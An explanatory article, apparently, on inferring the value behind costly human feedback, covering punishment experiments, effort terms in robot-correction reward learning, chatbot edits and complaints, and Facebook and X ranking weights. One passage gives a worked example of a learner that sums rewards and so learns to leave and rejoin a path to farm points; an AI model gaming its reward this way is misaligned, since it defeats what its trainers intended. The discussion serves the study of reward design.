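Other studies find that worse behaviour attracts more punishment. *Was altruism borne out of a universal willingness to punish?* (Jarrett, 2006) describes a project by Joseph Henrich and colleagues that used games with real money in many societies. The willingness to punish varied between cultures, but in every culture people were more likely to punish when the sharing was less equal.

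### Cost, impact and income

In *The demand for punishment*, Carpenter (2006) ran a similar experiment with 72 students, each of whom could see and punish only one other player. Removing one unit from that player's earnings cost between a quarter of a unit and four units. A 1% rise in the price reduced the amount of punishment by about 0.8%, after accounting for how much each player had contributed. In the sessions where the price rose over time, players had stopped punishing completely by the time it reached four units.

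Carpenter concluded from weak evidence that punishment is an inferior good, meaning that people buy less of it as their income rises. A 1% higher income was associated with 0.27% less punishment, but free riders both earned more and punished less. After Carpenter adjusted for free riding, the effect shrank to 0.09% and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

In *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, Nikiforakis and Normann (2005) varied the fine that each unit of punishment imposed. They also described punishment as an inferior good, meaning that people buy less of it as their income rises. The incomes were winnings within a game, though, so the results don't show whether a rich user would pay more than a poor one to complain about a chatbot.

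People also consider how much money their punishment takes from the target. Egas and Riedl (2008), in *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, varied both the cost of punishing and its impact, and found that the ratio between the two strongly affected how much people punished. Punishment kept contributions up only when it cost the punisher little and the target a lot. Even then, it destroyed more money than the extra cooperation created.

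### Six reasons to make the same payment

Suppose someone has 70p and a stranger has 50p. The stranger steals 20p, so the victim now has 50p and the thief has 70p. The victim can then pay 10p to reduce the thief's money by 30p, which would leave both with 40p. The victim might pay to deter the thief, enforce a rule against stealing, or get revenge. They might also want to avoid having less than the thief, make everyone equal, or improve their own relative position.

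*Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) separated these motives by changing the game. In one version, a computer decided whether the theft took place, so there was no thief to deter. In another, both players had 50p after the theft and the victim could pay 10p to remove 10p from the thief, which hurt the thief but left the two equal. In a third, the thief robbed someone else. The 2,010 participants, from Britain and the United States, made 12 decisions across six versions, and the paper compared their choices with the pattern expected from each motive.

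| Pattern that all 12 decisions fit | People |
|---|---|
| Never punish | 873 |
| Make everyone's money more equal | 136 |
| Avoid having less than the thief | 129 |
| Enforce a rule against stealing | 24 |
| Deter the thief | 15 |
| Get revenge | 11 |
| Get ahead or improve relative position | 6 |
| No exact fit | 816 |

Among the 321 people who punished and whose choices fitted a pattern exactly, 83% seemed to care about unequal payoffs. A learner would be mistaken to interpret their payments as a measure of how wrong stealing is, because the same people didn't pay to punish a thief who remained poor.

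Two-fifths of participants fitted no pattern, so these shares may not hold for punishers in general. Equality still ranked first among the motives for punishing in a statistical model that allowed for occasional slips. But its lead shrank when Claessens and colleagues added a pattern they hadn't planned for, in which people punished only thefts from someone else.

Inequality also can't explain some of the earlier results. Anderson and Putterman's players paid $1.20 to remove $1 in 23 cases. In 17 of them, the target had contributed no more than the punisher and so had earned at least as much. Paying more than the target lost could only leave the punisher further behind.

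Not punishing was ambiguous too. Of the people who never punished, 72% said they hadn't wanted to pay but would have reduced someone's money if it had been free. A developer who hears only from users willing to pay would count most of these people as having no objection.

### Punishing in secret and in public

People sometimes punish in secret, which they would have no reason to do if they only wanted to change the target's behaviour. In a 2010 experiment, Drew Fudenberg and Parag Pathak didn't tell players about the punishments they had received until the session was over, but players still punished low contributors. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) found that people often paid for punishment that the target would never learn about. This suggests that they wanted the target to suffer a loss even if the target learned nothing from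 it.

When punishment is public, people have another reason to pay for it. Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2016) let participants pay to punish someone who had been selfish towards a third person. Other participants then decided how much money to entrust to them. Those who had punished were trusted with more money than those who hadn't, and they did return more. Punishing was therefore a costly signal of the kind described in the previous section, but it signaled the punisher's own trustworthiness.

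Participants punished less when they could instead help the victim directly, which is better evidence of trustworthiness. The selfish act was the same in both cases, so the drop in punishment didn't mean they disapproved of it less. If a developer lets users see each other's complaints, how much they complain may therefore depend on what else they can do to impress each other.

Payment can also change what punishment means. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) reports an experiment with 950 people in which some were told that the person who could fine them would earn a bonus for doing so. People cooperated less when punishment was profitable. A fine is poor evidence of wrongdoing when the punisher earns money by imposing it, and so would be a fault reported by an annotator who receives a bonus for each one.

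### When people punish generosity

In public goods games, some people pay to punish players who contributed more than they did. Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues (2008) ran the same game in 16 cities and found that this kind of punishment was rare in places such as Boston and Melbourne, but about as heavy as the punishment of free riders in Muscat and Athens. A learner that treated every punishment as evidence of bad behaviour would have judged these higher contributors in Muscat and Athens about as harshly as free riders.

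The problem also appeared in Anderson and Putterman's American sample, where 23% of punishments targeted the group's highest contributor or someone tied for highest.

One explanation is that low contributors punish cooperators because they expect cooperators to punish them. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) let players punish in several stages, so they could wait and respond to punishment instead of guessing who would punish them. They found no evidence that people punished players who had cooperated more in the first stage, and concluded that punishing cooperators in ordinary experiments is mostly retaliation in advance. If that's right, the payment mostly shows what the punisher expects from the target.

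### When people are afraid to punish

Fear of retaliation can also suppress punishment, especially of the worst offences. In experiments like Anderson and Putterman's, punishers are protected because they are anonymous and never meet the target again. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) studied real encounters between strangers, where people could confront someone who broke a norm or refuse to help them later. Neither response became more common as the violation became more serious, but concern about retaliation increased.

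As violations become more serious, the cost of confronting the violator can rise faster than the wish to do it. Suppose stopping a minor violation is worth 10 to a bystander, who would lose 8 by confronting the violator. Stopping a serious violation is worth 20, but the violator is more dangerous, so the bystander would lose 22. The bystander confronts only the minor violator, and an observer who judged the offences by the response would wrongly conclude that the bystander objects more to the minor one.

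Guala (2010) raised a broader doubt about applying the laboratory results elsewhere. Few dispute that costly punishment raises cooperation in experiments, but evidence from anthropology and the history of shared resources doesn't support the idea that it sustains cooperation in real communities. The institutions people develop for themselves usually require little sacrifice from those who impose sanctions. People who pay a fee to punish others in a laboratory might therefore express disapproval quite differently when they have other options.

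### Punishment as a message

Punishment sometimes works without taking anything from the target. Carpenter describes an experiment by Masclet and colleagues in which players assigned each other disapproval points that had no effect on earnings. Free riders still contributed more afterwards. In a later version, people in poor areas of Ho Chi Minh City and Bangkok had to pay to send harmless sanctions of this kind. People in both cities did so, but contributions rose significantly only in Ho Chi Minh City.

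Mark Ho and colleagues (2019) asked people to train a virtual dog by rewarding and punishing its steps, and found that people used the feedback mainly to communicate what the dog should do. The trainers rewarded steps in the right direction without checking what a dog that only collected rewards would learn. This matters for machine learning because many systems treat rewards and punishments as amounts to add up.

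Suppose a trainer gives −1 when a dog steps off a path and +2 when it steps back on. The trainer means "stay on the path", but a dog that adds up the numbers gains a point each time it leaves and returns, so it learns to keep leaving and returning. Making each punishment costly to the trainer wouldn't fix this mistake, because the trainer never meant the numbers as measurements of value.

A better learner would account for why someone gave the feedback, as people do. Setayesh Radkani and Rebecca Saxe found that people who observe a decision to punish infer both how wrong the act was and what motivated the punisher.

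These two inferences depend on each other. Suppose half of all answers are seriously wrong and half of all users are hostile. Fair users complain about 80% of seriously wrong answers and 10% of the others, while hostile users complain about 80% of both. If the developer knows the user is fair, a complaint raises the chance that the answer is seriously wrong from 50% to 89%. If the developer knows the user is hostile, the chance stays at 50%. If the developer knows nothing about the user, a complaint raises both the chance that the answer is seriously wrong and the chance that the user is hostile from 50% to 64%.

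### Learning how each person complains

A learner can do better if it has several complaints from the same person. Anderson and Putterman's participants fell into three broad groups.

| Group | Share of participants | How often they punished | Response to free riding when punishment had a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely punished | 31% | 4% | No clear response |
| Punished selectively | 47% | 32% | Strong |
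| Punished aggressively | 22% | 67% | Almost none |

Multiplying the second column by the third shows that the aggressive group, 22% of the people, gave about 48% of the punishments. They paid real money to punish, but one could learn almost nothing about the target's contribution from their payments. When punishment was free, they punished free riders more than others, so charging them seems to have made their feedback less informative.

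A developer could look for the same difference among users by including some test answers with known faults, from trivial to serious. If a user complains much more about the serious faults, the learner should give that user's other complaints a lot of weight when estimating rewards. It should give them little weight if the user complains equally about all the faults, however much effort the complaints took. The developer should also vary how hard it is to complain and record the difficulty for each complaint, so that the learner can separate a change in difficulty from a change in how much users object.

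This requires repeated feedback from the same people, and many users complain only once. The learner has to assume that those users behave like a typical user, so a single costly complaint is much less certain evidence than the user's sacrifice suggests. Test faults also need to cover what users care about. Someone who ignores factual errors but always reports a condescending tone would look uninformative in a test that contained only factual errors.

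## How should a learner account for the effort behind a correction?

A learner should assume that people make a correction only when the improvement seems worth the effort. A correction that took a lot of work then suggests a large improvement, and a missing correction is only weak evidence of satisfaction if correcting would have been hard. Robotics researchers have built models like this, although in one prominent method the effort term cancels out and doesn't affect what the robot learns. In a test with 60 people, corrections that took more effort were at best slightly more precise. Nobody seems to have fitted an effort term to edits, rewrites or written complaints about chatbot answers.

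### Effort as a hurdle

Suppose a user notices a fault in an answer. Fixing it would improve the answer by Δ and cost the user c in effort, measured in the same units. The chance that the user fixes it is

P(correction) = σ(β(Δ − c))

where σ is the logistic function and β is the rationality coefficient. This is a noisy version of the rule that people send a signal when it is worth more to them than it costs. If the improvement exactly equals the effort, the user fixes the fault half the time.

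A learner can use the formula backwards to estimate Δ from what the user does. The table assumes that β is 1 and that the learner initially considers Δ equally likely to be 1 or 5.

| Effort c | Share of faults corrected | Chance that Δ is 5 after a correction | Chance that Δ is 5 after silence | Information per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 58% | 2% | 0.13 bits |
| 3 | 50% | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |
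| 10 | 0.3% | 98% | 49.8% | 0.003 bits |

When correcting takes no effort, users fix even small faults 73% of the time, so a correction reveals little about how much the fault mattered. At an effort of 3, they fix 88% of large faults and 12% of small ones, so both corrections and silence are informative. At an effort of 10, a correction is even stronger evidence that the fault is large, but users correct only about one fault in 300. Silence then barely changes the odds.

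Multiplying each label by the effort behind it would give free corrections no weight and give an effort of 10 more than three times the weight of an effort of 3. In the model, by contrast, the evidence for the larger value, measured in log-odds, is 0.3 with no effort, 2 with an effort of 3, and 4 with an effort of 10. More effort can't raise it above 4, because the ratio between the chances of fixing a large fault and a small one never exceeds e⁴. Multiplying also leaves out silence, since there is no label to multiply.

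To train a reward model this way, a developer would let Δ be the reward gap between the corrected answer and the original, and c the effort a correction takes. The loss for a correction is −log σ(β(Δ − c)). When β is 1, this is the margin loss Meta used for *Llama 2*, with effort as the margin. The loss for a fault the user left alone is −log σ(β(c − Δ)), which pulls the gap back down. To compute this second loss, the learner has to guess what the correction would have been, perhaps from other users' corrections of similar answers.

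With both losses, the best estimate for a fault that many users have seen is

Δ = c + (log-odds of a correction) / β

Suppose removing an unwanted emoji takes one click, an effort of 0.5, and 62% of users do it. Replacing a wrong legal citation takes an effort of 4, and 27% do it. With β at 1, the emoji fix is worth 1 and the citation fix is worth 3, though a developer who only counted corrections would rank the emoji fix first.

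The formula assumes that users notice the fault. If fixing a fault is worth 5 and takes an effort of 3, 88% of users who see it will fix it. If only half of all users see it, the overall rate drops to 44%, and the estimated value drops from 5 to 2.8.

### Choosing among several responses

People can usually do more than correct an answer or leave it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a general way to learn from many kinds of behaviour. The learner lists the options a person had, including ones that nobody spelled out, and works out what the robot would do under each. It then assumes that

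P(option) = exp(β × reward of option) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all options

For example, someone watching a robot can press its off switch, which makes it stand still for the rest of the task, or do nothing and let it carry on with its plan. Pressing the switch is therefore evidence that standing still is better than the plan, and not pressing it is evidence that the plan is better.

This formula has no term for effort. Jeon and colleagues mentioned burdens such as human time only when discussing how a robot decides which kind of feedback to request. But a developer can account for effort by subtracting it from each option's reward. If the only options are to correct or not, this gives the hurdle formula.

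What a learner should infer from a correction can depend on which other corrections were available. Suppose an answer gives the wrong deadline and is also badly written. Fixing the deadline is worth 3 and takes an effort of 1, while rewriting the whole answer takes an effort of 4. The learner initially assigns equal probability to the rewrite being worth 4 or 8. If the user rewrites the answer, the probability that the rewrite is worth 8 rises to 89%, because the user passed up the easier fix. Without that option, the same rewrite would raise the probability to only 66%.

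Jeon and colleagues called the choice between kinds of feedback a "meta-choice". Someone who switches a robot off has also decided against pushing it or giving it an instruction, which suggests that a small adjustment wouldn't have been enough.

A learner can be wrong about which options a user knows about. If a user doesn't know that an edit button exists, their silence isn't a choice, and a learner that treats it as one will overestimate how satisfied they are.

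### Learning from pushes on a robot arm

When a person pushes a robot arm, most controllers let the arm give way and then return to its original plan, so the person has to keep pushing. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treated the push as evidence that the robot had the wrong objective. In their model, the person wants to maximise

θ · features − λ × (size of push)²

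The features describe the task, such as how high a coffee cup is above the table. θ is the list of weights the person puts on them, and λ sets how much the person dislikes effort. The robot learns θ in three steps:

1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push, to estimate the path the person wanted.
2. It compares the features of the two paths.
3. It changes each weight in proportion to the difference in that feature, and plans a new path.

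The model includes an effort penalty, but the penalty cancels out of the update because the approximation that lets the robot learn while it is still moving treats the penalty as the same for every θ. A harder push still changes the weights more, but only because it bends the path further.

Suppose each centimetre that the cup moves down is worth w to the person, and pushing it down by d centimetres takes λd² in effort. The person does best by pushing until d = w / (2λ). If the cup moves 5 centimetres and λ is 0.1, then w is 1. If the arm is stiffer and λ is 0.4, then w is 4 for the same 5 centimetres. The simplified update is the same in both cases. A developer can correct for this by adjusting the learning rate if every push is equally tiring, but not if the arm is stiffer in some positions or some users are weaker than others.

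The robot was still useful without the effort term. Ten people corrected it on three tasks, such as keeping a cup upright, and spent less time and effort than with a robot that gave way and then returned to its plan.

A correction can also change features the person didn't mean to change. Someone who pulls a cup down towards the table may accidentally pull it towards themselves too. Losey and colleagues tried updating only the feature that had changed most. In simulations with clumsy pushes, this reduced the number of time steps that needed a correction from 5.2 to 3.6.

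### Several corrections that belong together

In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) studied two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries to the wrong place. A person could push only one arm at a time, so the first push squeezed or stretched the bag and the next one restored its shape. A robot that interpreted the first push in isolation would wrongly infer that the person didn't mind squashed groceries.

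Their method scores a whole series of corrections by adding up the reward of the path after each push and subtracting the total effort. It compares this score with the best one the person could have achieved under each candidate objective. If the person could have satisfied an objective with much less work, it is probably not the one they had in mind. Effort therefore affects what the robot learns, unlike in the update that Losey and colleagues used.

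Nine people each gave five series of corrections, and the robot had to pick the right objective out of three.

| What the robot learned from | Correct objective |
|---|---|
| The whole series | 82% |
| The final path only | 53% |
| Each push separately | 31% |

Treating each push separately was no better than guessing. This shows that the connections between corrections matter, but not how much the effort term helps, because the other two methods also penalised effort.

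The same problem can arise with a chatbot. A user who deletes a paragraph and then writes a shorter version of it hasn't asked the chatbot to remove the original content.

### A hurdle for stepping in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, used nearly the same formula as the hurdle model to predict when someone will take control of a robot:

P(intervene) = Φ(value of the person's action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

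Φ is an S-shaped curve much like σ, and c is higher when intervening takes more effort. The robot's value is an expectation because the person has to decide before seeing what the robot does. A person is more likely to step in when a robot arm moves quickly towards a glass jar than towards a plastic one, because the mistake would be worse. The robot also learns from the moments when nobody steps in.

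On four simulated tasks, this method matched or beat five others. But the simulated people followed the same formula that the robot used to interpret them, and the researchers chose c so that interventions happened less than 30% of the time. The simulations therefore show that the method works if people behave this way, but they don't test whether real people do.

### Do people behave this way?

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that put coloured shapes into holes. Without help, a competent robot would have succeeded in 75% of trials and an incompetent one in 25%. The robot's motion was predictable (a short, efficient path), legible (a path exaggerated to show early where the robot was going) or illegible (a path that hid its target).

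The researchers measured effort as the total force people applied over time, and precision as how close the gripper was to the right position and angle when they let go. The table shows the rank correlation between effort and precision, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the correction that took more effort was always the more precise one.

| Motion | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
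| Predictable | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Illegible | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Legible | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The team took this as support for the assumption that people trade effort against precision. The support is weak, because even at the highest correlation, effort accounts for only about 3% of the variation in corrections' precision ranks. Four of the six correlations are too small to distinguish from zero. For the incompetent robot, the correlation was significantly lower with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.0075). But this was the only one of 11 comparisons with p < 0.05, and the test treated corrections from the same person as independent.

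Precision is also different from preference strength. Participants expected a bonus for each successful trial, so every misplaced shape mattered equally. The study therefore couldn't show whether people work harder to fix the mistakes they care about more.

People also seemed to apply different standards to the two robots. They corrected the competent one about a second earlier when its motion was predictable or legible, perhaps because they expected more of it. A learner that assumed the same threshold for correcting both robots would wrongly infer that the competent robot's mistakes were worse.

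The paper reports that people failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures, compared with 2.8% of the competent robot's. They also made unnecessary corrections in 2.0% of the incompetent robot's successful trials and 9.8% of the competent robot's. The team suggested that people give an incompetent robot the benefit of the doubt and wait too long to correct it.

These rates imply about 1,290 corrections of the incompetent robot, though, but the appendix reports 1,411. The counts fit better if 11.3% is the share of uncorrected trials that were failures, which would be higher for an incompetent robot simply because it fails more often. So the evidence that people withhold needed corrections from incompetent robots is weak. On either reading, however, the lack of a correction was less reliable evidence of success when the robot was incompetent.

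### When people step in, and how well

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's actions were about as good when people stepped in as when they didn't, but people tended to step in after the robot had stalled or gone backwards for a while.

This contradicts models that compare the value of a single robot action with a fixed threshold. For chatbots, it suggests that a user might tolerate four mediocre answers and complain about the fifth. A learner that attributed the whole complaint to the fifth answer would rate that answer too low and the other four too high.

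The corrections were worse than people's ordinary demonstrations of the task and didn't consistently bring the robot closer to success. The effort behind a correction is therefore better evidence that something was wrong than that the learner should copy exactly what the person did.

Teegavarapu and colleagues instead gave the robot a bonus for actions people took during interventions, which encouraged it to try similar ones. A separate reward for completing the task determined what counted as success. They had to stop the bonus from spreading to the moments before an intervention, where it would have rewarded the behaviour that made people step in. A developer who simply gave extra reward to conversations with costly corrections could create the same problem.

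The timing of a correction can also help the learner infer what the person wants. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) found that knowing when a person stepped in helped a model guess early where that person wanted the robot to go, but added little when the model had to learn exactly which final positions were acceptable.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) converts 876 corrections from 120 people into pairwise comparisons. Pairs that ranked the corrected path above the robot's planned path worked well for inferring the person's goal. Other pairs compared moments before the correction, for instance by assuming that the robot's behaviour had been getting steadily worse, and these worked well for predicting when people would step in. Neither kind of pair includes effort, so a light touch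 and a long struggle produce the same comparisons.

### Misjudging β or c

If a learner overestimates β, it treats careless feedback as deliberate. Suppose again that Δ is 1 or 5 with equal odds, and that a correction takes an effort of 3. After three independent corrections, a learner that assumes β is 1 will put the chance of the larger value at 99.8%. If β is actually 0.25, the chance is 82%.

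In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They told people the robot's intended objective, asked for feedback, and found the β that best explained that feedback. They then used these estimates to learn unknown objectives.

In simulations, overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it, because the learner drew confident conclusions from mistakes. In a study with seven people, the controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from these demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request.

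A demonstration takes more work than a comparison, but it isn't always more informative. Ghosal and colleagues found that when people were very inconsistent, a comparison revealed more than a demonstration, even if β was the same for both. In that case, a learner that gave demonstrations more weight because they take more effort would rely more on the less informative feedback.

The advice to choose a low β when in doubt didn't account for the effort of giving feedback. When the model includes that effort, a low β can be harmful too. Suppose 12% of users correct a fault at an effort of 3, which gives log-odds of about −2. If β is 1, the correction is worth 3 − 2/1 = 1. A learner that assumes β is 0.5 would calculate 3 − 2/0.5 = −1 and wrongly treat the correction as making the answer worse.

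An error in c shifts the estimate of Δ by the same amount. In the same example, a learner that ignored effort would estimate Δ as −2 instead of 1. It would treat the other 88%'s silence as approval, when most of them thought the answer had a fault that wasn't worth fixing.

A developer can estimate both β and Δ by randomly varying the effort a correction takes. If 88% of users fix a fault at an effort of 1 and 50% fix it at an effort of 3, the log-odds fall by 2 as effort rises by 2, so β is 1. Δ is 3, the effort at which half of users make the correction. Economists estimate willingness to pay in the same way, with price in place of effort. If the developer measures effort in minutes of the user's time, Δ is in minutes too.

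Good values of β for different kinds of human feedback are still scarce. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds, including ratings, demonstrations and corrections, but they simulated all of the feedback. Their basic experiments assumed that people never make mistakes. Later experiments added noise, and they called for human studies to find realistic noise levels for each kind.

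### Edits, rewrites and complaints

Research on learning from text edits has used effort differently. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studied a model's answers and users' edited versions of them. A developer can train the model to imitate the edited version, treat it as preferred to the original, or measure how much the user changed and train the model to need fewer changes. Combining these methods worked better than any one of them in tests with simulated users on two writing tasks.

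Minimising the amount of editing makes sense if the goal is to save users work, but that amount is a poor measure of how much a fault mattered. Fixing a wrong date might take one edit and changing the tone of a whole email might take 200, but the tone isn't necessarily 200 times as important.

An unedited answer involves no editing effort, so the learner treats it as perfect. But the user may have seen a fault that wasn't worth fixing, or abandoned the answer because it was too bad to save. The paper's central assumption about how users edit doesn't include a minimum benefit that an improvement must offer before a user will make it.

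Accounting for effort would require a way to measure it, and the number of changed words is a rough measure. A user can change 200 words by typing "make this friendlier" to the chatbot, but might need ten minutes to find the right date to replace a wrong one. A developer could test the hurdle model by offering a one-click fix to a random half of users and making the other half type the correction. If the model is right, having to type should lower the log-odds of a correction equally for serious and minor faults, as long as the extra effort is the same.

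Edits should be easier to interpret than written complaints. A user who edits an email gets a better email at once, so Δ is the improvement in that email. A complaint usually leaves the user with the same bad answer and helps the user only if the developer changes something later. The learner has to estimate how likely the user thought such a change was, as well as how much effort the complaint took.

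## What happened when platforms gave costlier actions more weight?

Facebook and Twitter both ranked posts with formulas that gave a written reply far more weight than a like. This slowed the decline in comments on Facebook, but Facebook's staff found that the formula also favoured angry and misleading posts. The effort behind a comment shows how much someone wanted to comment, and people can strongly want to comment on a post they wish they had never seen. Researchers used Twitter's data to estimate what each action shows about value and found that a retweet was better evidence than a reply.

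A feed of this kind predicts what each user will do with each post, then adds up the predictions:

score = sum of (weight of action × predicted chance of action)

If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 30, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The reply, though rarer, contributes three-quarters of the score.

### Thirty points for a comment

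In January 2018, Facebook announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that it would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Reporters obtained the weights for different types of interaction in 2021, from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had disclosed to the US authorities. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) lists the weights for the first half of 2018.

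| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment needed about five different words to count as significant. Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people only shared a group and by 0.3 if they were strangers, so a significant comment from a stranger still earned 9 of the full 30 points.

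According to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), effort was part of Facebook's reasoning. The company thought an emoji reaction showed a stronger impression than a like because it took an extra step, and that a reply showed even more effort.

Facebook's weights also served other purposes. Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also gave some posts extra likes or comments in experiments, and used the results to predict how many more posts their authors would write, so a comment's 30 points partly reflected how well comments kept people posting. Facebook also set high weights on new features it wanted people to use, and a live video could get up to 600 times the weight of other posts.

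### What Facebook's own researchers found

The change had some of the effects Facebook wanted. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that it slowed the fall in comments and that users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant ones. But in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse.

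Company researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In November 2018, one of them reported that links to BuzzFeed, an online publisher, got more clicks when the comments below them were more negative, and that other publishers had the same problem. In 2019, data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on low-quality political news and health misinformation.

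Publishers and political parties adapted. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One successful BuzzFeed post, a list of things that almost all white people are supposedly guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it. If all the comments were long enough to count as significant, they were worth 480,000 points, or 144,000 if every commenter was a stranger. One Polish party estimated that the new formula had increased the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%.

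Facebook changed the weights several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Emoji reactions fall from 5 likes to 4 |
| Spring 2020 | For political and health posts, Facebook stops boosting those likely to attract comments and shares further down a chain of reshares |
| 2020 | All emoji reactions fall to 1.5 likes |
| Autumn 2020 | "Angry" falls to 0, "love" and "sad" rise to 2, and single-character comments stop counting |
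| August 2021 | Facebook expands tests that give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts |

Until the autumn of 2020, a comment containing only a full stop carried the same weight as 15 likes, and people posted such comments to push posts up the feed.

After Facebook cut the weight on "angry" to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before. Facebook didn't choose zero purely on evidence about value. The team had also considered 0.5, and Metz quotes a proposal in which it asked the communications staff which number would be easier to defend in public.

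### What the documents can't show

Facebook's 2018 change raised the weight of costly actions and also favoured friends over publishers, so a comparison of Facebook before and after can't isolate the effect of the weights. Politics was changing too. Insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began before the new formula, with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017.

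Some of the witnesses had their own reasons to complain about the change. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party whose messaging has become more negative may prefer to blame an algorithm. Accounts also differ on how people's use of Facebook changed. Hagey and Horwitz report that people spent less time on Facebook after the change, but according to an internal note cited by Metz, they spent more time looking at their feeds.

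Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* also warned that journalists had been naive about the role of staff posts inside the company. An employee's memo doesn't necessarily state the company's conclusion.

Anger may have received too much of the blame. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* pointed out that all five new emojis had the higher weight. In one week, users clicked "angry" 429 million times, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points per emoji, the angry reactions would have been worth about 2 billion points, compared with 55 billion for love and 63 billion for likes. Anger could still have decided how particular posts ranked, especially since posts that made people angry also attracted comments.

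The best evidence comes from tests that changed one part of the ranking formula. When Facebook reduced the boost for posts likely to do well further down a chain of reshares, less false content spread on the topics it tested. This supports the claim that giving costly actions a high weight caused some of the harm, but it doesn't show how much.

### Why effort was misleading

Someone who spends two minutes telling BuzzFeed that its article is offensive must think saying so is worth at least two minutes. But their comment doesn't set a minimum on how much they valued seeing the article, which they might have paid to avoid. A friend who spends two minutes congratulating a new parent may have enjoyed the post a great deal, yet the formula gave both comments 30 points.

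A platform can even get the direction of a preference wrong. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, but clicking it made Facebook show them more posts of the same kind.

In Spence's theory of costly signals, the person who spends effort or money on a signal also benefits from it. On Facebook, commenters did the work, but publishers got the audience. A publisher could therefore gain reach by provoking people into actions that took effort, such as commenting, with little effort of its own. Requiring more effort from commenters wouldn't have fixed this, because the angriest people might have been the last to stop.

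Most of these actions were also not intended to influence the ranking system. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Users did some things to steer their feeds, but much of their behaviour was just part of watching and reading. The same action could also mean opposite things. For example, one user quickly skips videos she normally enjoys because she wants more variety.

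People's choices also depend on what a platform displays next to a post. In an experiment in *Beyond Likes* (Wu and Zhao, 2025), participants choosing between comments picked the one that an AI system had rated as more constructive 51% of the time when they saw only popularity scores, and 69% of the time when they also saw the AI's ratings. A learner that treats such choices as evidence of fixed preferences will partly learn the effects of the platform's design.

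### The weights at Twitter and X

Twitter, now called X, published its ranking code in March 2023. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* (CSMaP) and *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* (helloai) report some of the weights. These weights reflect one point in time, because Twitter revised the published file soon after its release, according to *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute).

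X added its current weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that copying a link to a post then counted as much as 40 likes. The December figures below come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (Mick), a user's reading of the latest code. The table converts all the weights into likes.

| Action | 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
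| Retweet | 2 | – |
| Reply | 54 | 28, if the two users follow each other |
| Reply that the author answers | 150 | – |
| Copying a link | – | 28 |
| "Not interested" | – | −79 |
| Report | −738 | – |

Replies still count for much more than likes. But the largest weight in the December column is on "not interested", which takes almost no effort to click. A 1% chance that a user will click it cancels out a 79% chance of a like. X has raised this weight repeatedly, from 43.2 points in August to 55.7 in December. In 2023, the Knight Institute welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback because it lets users improve their feeds by saying what they don't want.

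X is also dealing with adaptation. It now labels posts that push people to reply, and its code includes a rule that excludes predicted replies from the ranking of posts with that label. Mick could not confirm that this rule is active, because one switch is missing from the public code.

### Learning the weights from one deliberate click

A developer can start from one action whose meaning is clear and learn what the others show, instead of choosing weights by hand. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) did this in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, using data from millions of Twitter users. Their starting action, or anchor, was clicking "See less often" on a notification about a tweet. They assumed nobody clicks this on a notification they value.

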